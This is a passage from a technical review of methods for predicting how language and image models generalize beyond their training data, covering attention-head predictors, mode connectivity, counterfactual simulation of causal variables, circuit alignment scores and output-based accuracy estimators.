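| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a random split, the training settings predicted the rule better than the attention did, so there was no need to look inside the models. This test is also fairly easy, because one-layer models make up a third of the group and depth alone is enough to classify them. In the second test, all the held-out models had the same depth and weight decay, so the third predictor could distinguish them only by width and was almost certain to do no better than chance.

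The 0.73 is more relevant to a developer whose candidate models share an architecture and training settings. It is comparable to the pairwise accuracy in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, except that here every pair contains one model of each kind. The attention statistics did about as well as the hierarchical head, although they aren't defined in terms of nesting. So a developer might be able to compute a useful predictor without knowing the rule, but would still need many models with known OOD behaviour to fit it.

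### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 larger models that turn English statements into questions. They followed the training procedure of Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*. From "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the model should produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could learn to move the first auxiliary verb (a linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English). In the familiar questions these are always the same word. In the OOD sentence "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", they differ:

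- Linear rule: "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"
- Hierarchical rule: "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

All 79 models have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Like the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned, they differ essentially only in their random seeds, so training settings can't help to predict which rule a model learned. All the models were perfect on familiar sentences.

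A model has the attention pattern if, just before it starts the question, a head in its first three layers puts more than 0.2 of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. The published precision (76%) and recall (85%) imply that 45 of those 59 mostly followed the hierarchical rule on OOD sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 models without the head. The difference is real, but the F1 score of 0.80 overstates it, because 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the hierarchical rule and predicting that rule for every model would give the same score. In cross-validation, where each model is scored by a predictor fitted on the others, the head ranked a model that mostly followed the hierarchical rule above one that did not with probability 0.76.

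Familiar data also can't show that the "Main Auxiliary-Detecting" head detects the main auxiliary. The main auxiliary always comes first in those sentences, so a head that detected the first auxiliary would give the same results. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe the same ambiguity in a translation model trained on text in which all doctors are male and all males are doctors. A neuron that responds to doctors can't be distinguished from one that responds to men until new data includes female doctors or men who aren't doctors. They argue that an interpretation should hold on such data before anyone relies on it. Li and colleagues' result suggests that a pattern can have some predictive value even when its meaning is unresolved.

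The rule a model follows may also keep changing during training. Qin and colleagues measured OOD accuracy every 2,000 steps. In some runs it swung up and down throughout training, although accuracy on familiar data stayed stable. Runs with stable OOD accuracy always ended at 100% or 0%. In an unstable run, a correct prediction about one checkpoint could be wrong about a checkpoint saved slightly later.

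### Prediction without causal support

Researchers who planted shortcuts judged attributions by whether they identified what the model used. Li and colleagues tested whether their bracket models used the hierarchical heads by flattening the attention, so that every head attended equally to all earlier tokens. If the heads implement the nesting rule, flattening should lower OOD accuracy.

Flattening the heads' attention made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less reliably, but made models with sign-matching heads follow it more reliably. The sign-matching heads were therefore making models follow the rule less reliably, even though their presence was about as good a sign that a model followed it as the presence of violation-detecting heads. Flattening one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects, as did replacing each head's attention with its average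 over the dataset.

This reversal depends on sorting the heads by their behaviour on OOD strings. When Li and colleagues sorted them by behaviour on familiar strings, the kind a developer would have, removing either type tended to lower OOD accuracy. One reason may be that a head can change type. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on OOD strings.

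In the question models, removing the predictive heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, and all 59 models kept perfect accuracy on familiar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal in the bracket models as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result. They suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may work properly on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones.

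A factor computed from unfaithful attributions could still rank models correctly, but it is hard to know when that ranking will hold for other models. Researchers have a reason to expect a predictor based on causal variables to hold, because they have checked that changing those variables changes the output. If a predictor is only correlated with the rule, they have to test it again on each new kind of model.

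The causal tests also had a problem, because the same intervention affected familiar and OOD data differently. Flattening all the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but often changed OOD accuracy a lot. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have several mechanisms that can replace each other on familiar data but become unreliable on new data. If so, a developer who removes a component and sees no change in accuracy on familiar data can't conclude that the component is unimportant.

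### A heuristic that appears only on new strings

Some one-layer models' answers on the OOD strings followed a simple rule: accept the string if the first bracket is an opening one. The rule correctly rejects the roughly 55% of OOD strings that begin with a closing bracket, so these models scored about 55%, which could be mistaken for guessing. Of the 30 one-layer models without weight decay, 18 followed this rule.

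| String | Data | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-symbol rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `(())` | familiar | valid | valid | valid |
| `(()(` | familiar | invalid | invalid | valid |
| `())(()` | OOD | valid | invalid | valid |
| `)(()` | OOD | valid | invalid | invalid |

These models can't be using the first-symbol rule alone on familiar data. About half of the invalid familiar strings begin with an opening bracket, so the rule would score only about 75% on this data, while the models score at least 99%. Li and colleagues infer that another mechanism handles familiar strings and that the first-symbol rule determines the output on OOD strings. Many one-layer models seem to follow the first-symbol rule for part of training, and weight decay appears to remove what is left of it.

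A model would produce the same answers if it used a single combined rule that accepts a string only when its counts are equal and it begins with an opening bracket. This rule fits all the training data. On the OOD strings the counts are always equal, so only the first bracket matters. Whether the models compute this rule is unknown, but it shows how easily an explanation could miss the heuristic. Changing any one bracket in a valid familiar string makes the counts unequal, so a model with the combined rule and a model that only counts would both reject the result. Only a string with equal counts that begins with a closing bracket would distinguish the two models, and no familiar string is like that.

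This is a reason to compute explanations on OOD examples, as Singhal and colleagues did, even though it takes more work. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, give further evidence from a harder bracket task with 20 types of bracket. They simplified the vectors that determine a two-layer Transformer's attention, as researchers often do to make models easier to interpret. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was almost perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so anyone relying on it would have underestimated the original. Another simplification, in which each token attends to only one other, slightly overestimated accuracy on strings with deeper nesting.

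### Fine-tuned classifiers and the paths between them

Li and colleagues' experiments are a proof of concept in small models trained on synthetic data, with the competing rules known in advance and a large group of models to compare. The researchers expect the approach to be harder in larger models, where random variation has less effect and individual heads matter less. Earlier work instead used the weights of ordinary fine-tuned classifiers as evidence.

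Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared models that start from the same pretrained BERT. If two models have weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, one can build a series of mixtures $\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2$ and measure their loss, or error, on familiar data. Sometimes the loss stays low all the way from one model to the other. Sometimes the mixtures are much worse than either model. The height of this barrier is

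$$\mathrm{BH}(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \leq \alpha \leq 1}\bigl[L(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_2)\bigr].$$

For example, suppose two models have losses of 0.4 and 0.5, and the worst mixture is halfway between them, with a loss of 0.75. The barrier is then 0.30. Juneja and colleagues used the highest barrier on any part of the line as the distance between two models, and grouped the models into two clusters by these distances. They did this for McCoy and colleagues' 100 MNLI models, 100 models trained on QQP, and 48 trained on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. The OOD sentences for CoLA come from linguistics papers that the training set doesn't use.

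| Training data | Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | MNLI (accuracy) | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap heuristic wrong (accuracy) | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | QQP (F1) | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS (F1) | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | Familiar sources (correlation with the labels) | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | New sources (correlation with the labels) | 0.537 | 0.576 |

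The MNLI result is the most useful for a developer. The smaller cluster, the bag-of-words group, contains 12 models, and the best of them scored only about 16% on the lexical overlap cases. A developer could have separated these models from the rest using only familiar data, and Juneja and colleagues found that even the training data were enough.

But accuracy on the same test varied among the other 88 models, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in accuracy, based on the published means and standard deviations. Each model's distance from the centre of each cluster predicted accuracy better. Its correlation with accuracy on these cases had a magnitude of 0.65 when Juneja and colleagues measured the loss on only 256 examples, and the magnitude was larger with their usual 512.

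A developer also can't tell from the clusters alone which group generalises better. On MNLI, the smaller cluster did much worse on lexical overlap, but its models tended to do better on the cases where the constituent heuristic fails. On CoLA, the smaller cluster was a single model, and it had the highest OOD score of all 48. The developer would need some OOD examples to decide which cluster to pick a model from.

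Juneja and colleagues considered whether the clusters simply separate good models from bad ones. For MNLI, the opposite results on the two kinds of HANS cases are evidence against this. The QQP clusters are less convincing, because even the best model in the smaller cluster scored five standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on QQP itself. Accuracy on familiar data would therefore have separated the two groups. The two groups differed by only 0.012 on PAWS.

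*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) states the underlying idea as a conjecture that two models must rely on different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after allowing for equivalent rearrangements of their neurons. The conjecture doesn't imply that two models joined by such a path use the same mechanism. Pretrained models also don't always produce clear groups. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI, they found barriers of similar size but no distinct clusters. Comparing all pairs of 100 models took 114 hours of GPU time, though comparing a handful of candidates would take far less.

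Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, later applied the test to much larger models. They fine-tuned three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on English or on another language, by training small sets of added weights. They then mixed the English and foreign-language weights and measured performance in the other language. For entailment and question answering, the paths between the two sets of weights were mostly flat. For mathematics, none of the four pairs they examined met their definition of connected, which also requires the English version to perform as well as the other. Their test uses labelled examples in the target language, so it measures how well the English version transfers but doesn't predict it. In two of the four mathematics pairs, a barrier separated versions that performed about equally well, so a barrier doesn't always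 mean that one model is worse on the new data.

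## Predicting correctness and rankings from causal variables and circuits

The methods so far give each model a single score, but a developer may also want to know which of a model's answers to trust on new data. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, trained a small classifier to predict whether each answer is correct from features of its attributions. The classifier replaces a hand-designed factor, so the developer doesn't have to name a heuristic but does have to supply examples of right and wrong answers. The classifier learns from these which attribution patterns go with errors. The attributions needn't be faithful for this to work, as long as the same patterns go with errors in the new domain.

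In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested which signals still predict whether a model's answer is right when the data change. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 8 billion parameters, and compared its confidence, internal features chosen without regard to their function, and internal variables known to cause its answers. They evaluated each signal by AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance.

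### Copying a variable from one question into another

One of their five tasks, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies within a range, for example whether 5.50 dollars is between 2 and 9 dollars. Earlier research proposed that a language model solves this with two internal true/false variables. $P$ is true if the price is above the lower bound, $Q$ is true if it is below the upper bound, and the model answers "yes" only if both are true.

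Counterfactual simulation checks whether the model has computed these variables properly for a new question:

1. Collect familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Find where the model stores $P$. Training on pairs of these questions looks for a few directions in the model's internal vector such that copying them from one question to another changes the answer exactly as a change in $P$ should.
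3. Copy the new question's $P$ into a familiar question. Suppose the familiar one asks whether an item at 4 dollars costs between 6 and 9 dollars. There $P$ is false and $Q$ is true, so the model answers "no". In the new question $P$ should be true, so the copy should change the answer to "yes".
4. Repeat this with other familiar questions, and do the same for $Q$. The score is the share of copies that give the expected answer.

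If the rows of a matrix $U$ are the directions found in step 2, and are perpendicular and of length 1, the copy in step 3 replaces the familiar question's vector $r_{\text{fam}}$ with

$$r_{\text{fam}} + U^{\top}U\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{fam}}).$$

Everything outside those directions stays as it was.

Value probing takes less compute because it doesn't rerun the model on other questions. It trains a linear classifier to read the value of $P$ from the same directions. The score for a new answer is the probability that the classifier assigns to its most likely value. A probability of 0.98 suggests that the model has a definite result for the comparison, while 0.55 suggests that it doesn't. The score only measures how definite the stored value is, so an answer would still score highly if the model had clearly stored the wrong value.

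For the OOD test, Huang and colleagues replaced the dollar sign with another currency symbol, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The table also includes correctness probes, linear classifiers trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from an internal vector.

| Method | AUC-ROC, dollar prices | AUC-ROC, other currency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence, first tokens of the answer | 0.793 | 0.631 |
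| Correctness probe, features unrelated to the task | 0.595 | 0.556 |
| Correctness probe, last token of the question | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Correctness probe, causal variables | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| Counterfactual simulation, token probabilities | 0.790 | 0.624 |
| Counterfactual simulation, "yes" or "no" answer | 0.907 | 0.856 |

A developer who chose the method with the best score on dollar prices would have picked a correctness probe, but when the currency changed, the probe on the last token scored slightly below confidence. Counterfactual simulation's score fell much less. However, its advantage depended on comparing the final "yes" or "no". The version that compares token probabilities uses the same causal variables but did no better than confidence.

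PriceTag tests the method but isn't a practical use for it. Huang and colleagues infer a variable's expected value from either the new question or the model's answer to it. In PriceTag, the prices determine both variables, so a developer who can work out the variables also knows the right answer and doesn't need a prediction.

Their test on RAVEL, a dataset of facts about cities, is closer to a real use. The model has to complete a list with the country of a given city, and the causal variable is the country it has retrieved. If copying this variable into familiar prompts makes the model name the same country there as in its original answer, the score is high. Nobody has to know the right country. In the OOD prompts, both worked examples came from a single country and the question was about a city elsewhere:

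| Country of both examples | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score (AUC-ROC) | Counterfactual simulation (AUC-ROC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.792 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.739 | 0.931 |

Accuracy on familiar prompts was 90%. Confidence predicted correctness as well as counterfactual simulation did when the new prompts barely affected accuracy, but much worse when accuracy fell by 12 points or more.

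Across all five tasks, counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten OOD tests. It is weaker where researchers know little about how the model solves the task. On familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from abstract algebra to law, it scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. Value probing scored only 0.603 on familiar RAVEL prompts, where it has to distinguish many countries instead of two values. Counterfactual simulation also takes a lot of compute because it runs the model once for every copy, so Huang and colleagues didn't try it on a 70-billion-parameter model.

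Li and colleagues had found attention patterns that predicted a model's rule without causing it. Huang and colleagues also found that some features in early layers had strong causal effects on the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it answers correctly. A causal test can therefore rule out irrelevant features, but researchers still need to check whether the features that pass separate right answers from wrong ones.

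Predicting whether single answers are correct isn't yet enough to rank models. AUC-ROC doesn't show whether a developer could choose the better model by averaging each model's scores over many unlabelled examples. Adding 0.1 to all of one model's scores would raise its average without changing its AUC-ROC. Huang and colleagues don't compare averages between models, and to do so they would have to locate the variables separately in each one.

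### Comparing circuits across image styles

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri et al., 2026) ranks whole models, though only image classifiers. It compares circuits, the small networks of internal units and connections that matter most for a prediction. The reasoning is that if a model uses the same circuit to recognise a dog in photos and in paintings, it is more likely to recognise one in a cartoon.

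To find the circuit for a class, they set each candidate unit to zero and measure how much the score for that class changes. They keep the units with the largest effects and add a connection where switching off one unit changes another's activity. Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another. The Circuit Alignment Score is

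$$\mathrm{CAS} = \bar S_{\text{same}} - \bar S_{\text{different}}.$$

Here $\bar S_{\text{same}}$ is the average similarity between circuits for the same class ($i = j$), and $\bar S_{\text{different}}$ is the average over all pairs of different classes. Suppose the similarity across two styles is 0.8 for the dog circuits, 0.6 for the horse circuits, and 0.3 and 0.1 for the two dog–horse pairs. The score is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

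The main test used PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Banerjee and colleagues trained 48 models on three styles at a time and tested them on the fourth. The models combine four architectures, four training methods and three forms of regularisation. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and OOD accuracy, on PACS and on two larger image datasets:

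| Predictor | Data from the new style | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circuit Alignment Score | none | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on familiar styles | none | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | none | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between models | unlabelled images | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Thresholded confidence | unlabelled images | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

CKA compares the overall geometry of a model's activations instead of its circuits. The Circuit Alignment Score did better than CKA and both predictors that saw images in the new style.

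Banerjee and colleagues say their score needs only a trained model's weights and no data from the new domain. Their appendix supports the second claim, because they compare circuits only between the training styles. But the score needs more than the weights, because they first train small extra modules inside a frozen pretrained network and then find each circuit by running the model on images labelled by class.

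The score also needs several training domains. With only one, it reduces to comparing a model's circuits with themselves, and its rank correlation with OOD accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52. Many developers who fine-tune a language model on one dataset would have only one training domain.

Having several domains wouldn't help if the shortcut worked in all of them. Suppose a developer had entailment data from five genres, and in each genre a hypothesis copied from the premise nearly always followed from it. A model that matches subsequences might use the same circuit in every genre and get a high Circuit Alignment Score, then fail on HANS. The score can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut makes circuits differ between the training domains or makes the circuits for different classes more alike.

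### What the guarantee covers

Banerjee and colleagues prove that their ranking becomes reliable as the number of domains grows. Let $m$ be the difference between two models' average scores over all possible domains, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that difference from one domain to another. With $M$ randomly drawn domains, the probability of ranking the two models in the wrong order is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}.$$

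If $\sigma$ is as large as $m$, the theorem guarantees only that this probability is at most one third with three domains. The theorem also concerns only the order of the models' average scores. To extend it to the order of their accuracies, Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model with higher OOD accuracy always has a higher average score. They prove a related result for models with perfect OOD accuracy, but otherwise support the assumption only with the observed correlations. The guarantee therefore adds little independent evidence that the score predicts accuracy. If the assumption held exactly, the rank correlation would approach 1 with enough domains, but the reported 0.88 comes from only three domains.

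The 0.88 itself may also be unreliable, because the source of the true OOD accuracies is unclear. The main text describes testing the models on the held-out style, but a footnote cites the repository of DomainBed, a public benchmark, as the source of the accuracies. If they came from there, they might belong to different trained models than those whose circuits were compared.

The models also fall into groups by training method. Those trained in the ordinary way have low scores and low OOD accuracy, and those trained with a method called IRM have high scores and high accuracy. This pattern is unusual. In *ODP-Bench*, a comparison of methods for predicting OOD accuracy, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) write that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ordinary training. A score that mainly identified the training method would do well on these 48 models but wouldn't help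 with a hundred BERT models that differ only in their random seeds.

*Inside-Out* (2026) applies a similar idea to vision transformers, image models with the same basic design as language models. Its Dependency Depth Bias ranks models before deployment, using unlabelled images from the new domain. Its Circuit Shift Score tracks how one model's circuit changes as the data change. The paper reports that these two measures correlate with performance better than existing ones, by an average of 11.0% and 45.3% respectively.

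On PACS, Dependency Depth Bias predicted OOD accuracy only slightly better than accuracy on the training style did. Averaged over the twelve combinations of training style and test style in the paper's supplement, the rank correlation with OOD accuracy was 0.90 for the output-based version of Dependency Depth Bias and 0.88 for accuracy on the training style. The models were easy to rank by accuracy on the training style because it varied so widely, from an average of 48% for networks trained without any pretraining to 97% for pretrained ones. A circuit measure would be more valuable for models that are nearly equal in this accuracy, but this test provides little evidence about that case.

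### Estimates from outputs alone

Explanations take effort to compute and interpret, so they should be compared with methods that need only a model's outputs on unlabelled data. Thresholded confidence is one of the simplest. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, describe it in two steps. First, choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of familiar examples with confidence above $t$ equals the model's accuracy on them. Then estimate its accuracy on $n$ new examples as

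$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{confidence on example } i > t\bigr].$$

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 familiar examples right, $t$ is the value that 900 of its confidence scores exceed. If its scores exceed $t$ on only 700 of 1,000 new examples, the estimated accuracy is 70%. Unlike the plain confidence baseline of Singhal and colleagues, this method adjusts for models that are generally overconfident or underconfident. It fails when a model assigns high confidence to its wrong answers.

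Agreement methods compare the answers of several models. For many datasets, models' OOD accuracy rises linearly with their accuracy on familiar data, and the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a developer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its accuracy on familiar data.

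This method can also fail when models share a shortcut. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models scored at most 4% on the HANS cases with a passive premise. Each must have wrongly answered "entailment" on at least 96% of these cases, so any two models agreed on a wrong answer in at least 92% of them.

Yu and colleagues tested ten output-based and feature-based methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 trained models. These are some of the rank correlations with true accuracy:

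| Dataset | What changes | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial image corruption | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| PACS | image style | 0.708 | 0.909 |
| Amazon | authors of product reviews | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CivilComments | groups mentioned in comments | 0.806 | 0.818 |
| Waterbirds | background behind the bird | 0.219 | 0.473 |
| CelebA | link between hair colour and sex | 0.392 | 0.162 |
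| CheXpert | patient group in chest X-rays | 0.052 | −0.530 |

On PACS, agreement reached 0.909 here but only 0.72 in Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, where the Circuit Alignment Score reached 0.88. The two studies used different models, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, and the circuit score's lead could depend on the models used.

The last three datasets are the most relevant to shortcuts because each tests a subgroup for which a pattern in the training data fails, such as blond men in CelebA, where most blond people in the training images are women. On each of these datasets, at most one of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7. Testing on subgroups doesn't explain this by itself, because when Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on single classes of PACS, where no such misleading pattern was involved, the average correlations were between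 0.64 and 0.79. Output-based methods therefore seem weakest where a measure of heuristic reliance would be most useful, although *ODP-Bench* includes no attribution or circuit methods for comparison.

Amazon and CivilComments are the only text datasets. Both methods in the table did well on them, but the CivilComments result may not extend to the comments where a shortcut fails. Salaudeen and colleagues found that failures on a large part of that dataset may not show in the overall accuracy. Other output-based methods did badly on both text datasets. Deng and colleagues recommend the nuclear norm, which is high when a model is confident and spreads its predictions over many classes, but in Yu and colleagues' test its rank correlation was 0.077 on Amazon and −0.779 on CivilComments.

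### A cheap rival on HANS

None of these studies tests circuits or causal variables on Singhal and colleagues' problem of ranking fine-tuned language models that have similar accuracy on familiar data but rely on a shortcut to different degrees. A fair test would also have to include the simplest use of unlabelled outputs, counting the models' answers.

Suppose a share $e$ of the new examples are true entailments and every model gets nearly all of those right, as the four models that McCoy and colleagues first tested on HANS did. All the errors are then wrong "entailment" answers. If a model answers "entailment" on a share $s$ of the examples, its accuracy is

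$$A = 1 + e - s.$$

The value of $e$ is the same for every model, so the developer can rank the models without knowing it. The model that answers "entailment" least often is the most accurate. On a set that is half entailments, a model that answers "entailment" 95% of the time has an accuracy of 55%, and one that does so 75% of the time has an accuracy of 75%.

Like a factor, counting requires knowing which shortcut the models use and which label it favours. It needs no attributions, and the developer can use hundreds of unlabelled examples instead of ten labelled ones. It would fail if a model gave fewer "entailment" answers because it had started to reject true entailments. This happened with the BERT model that McCoy and colleagues retrained on only some of the HANS templates, and counting would have treated that model's errors as improvements.
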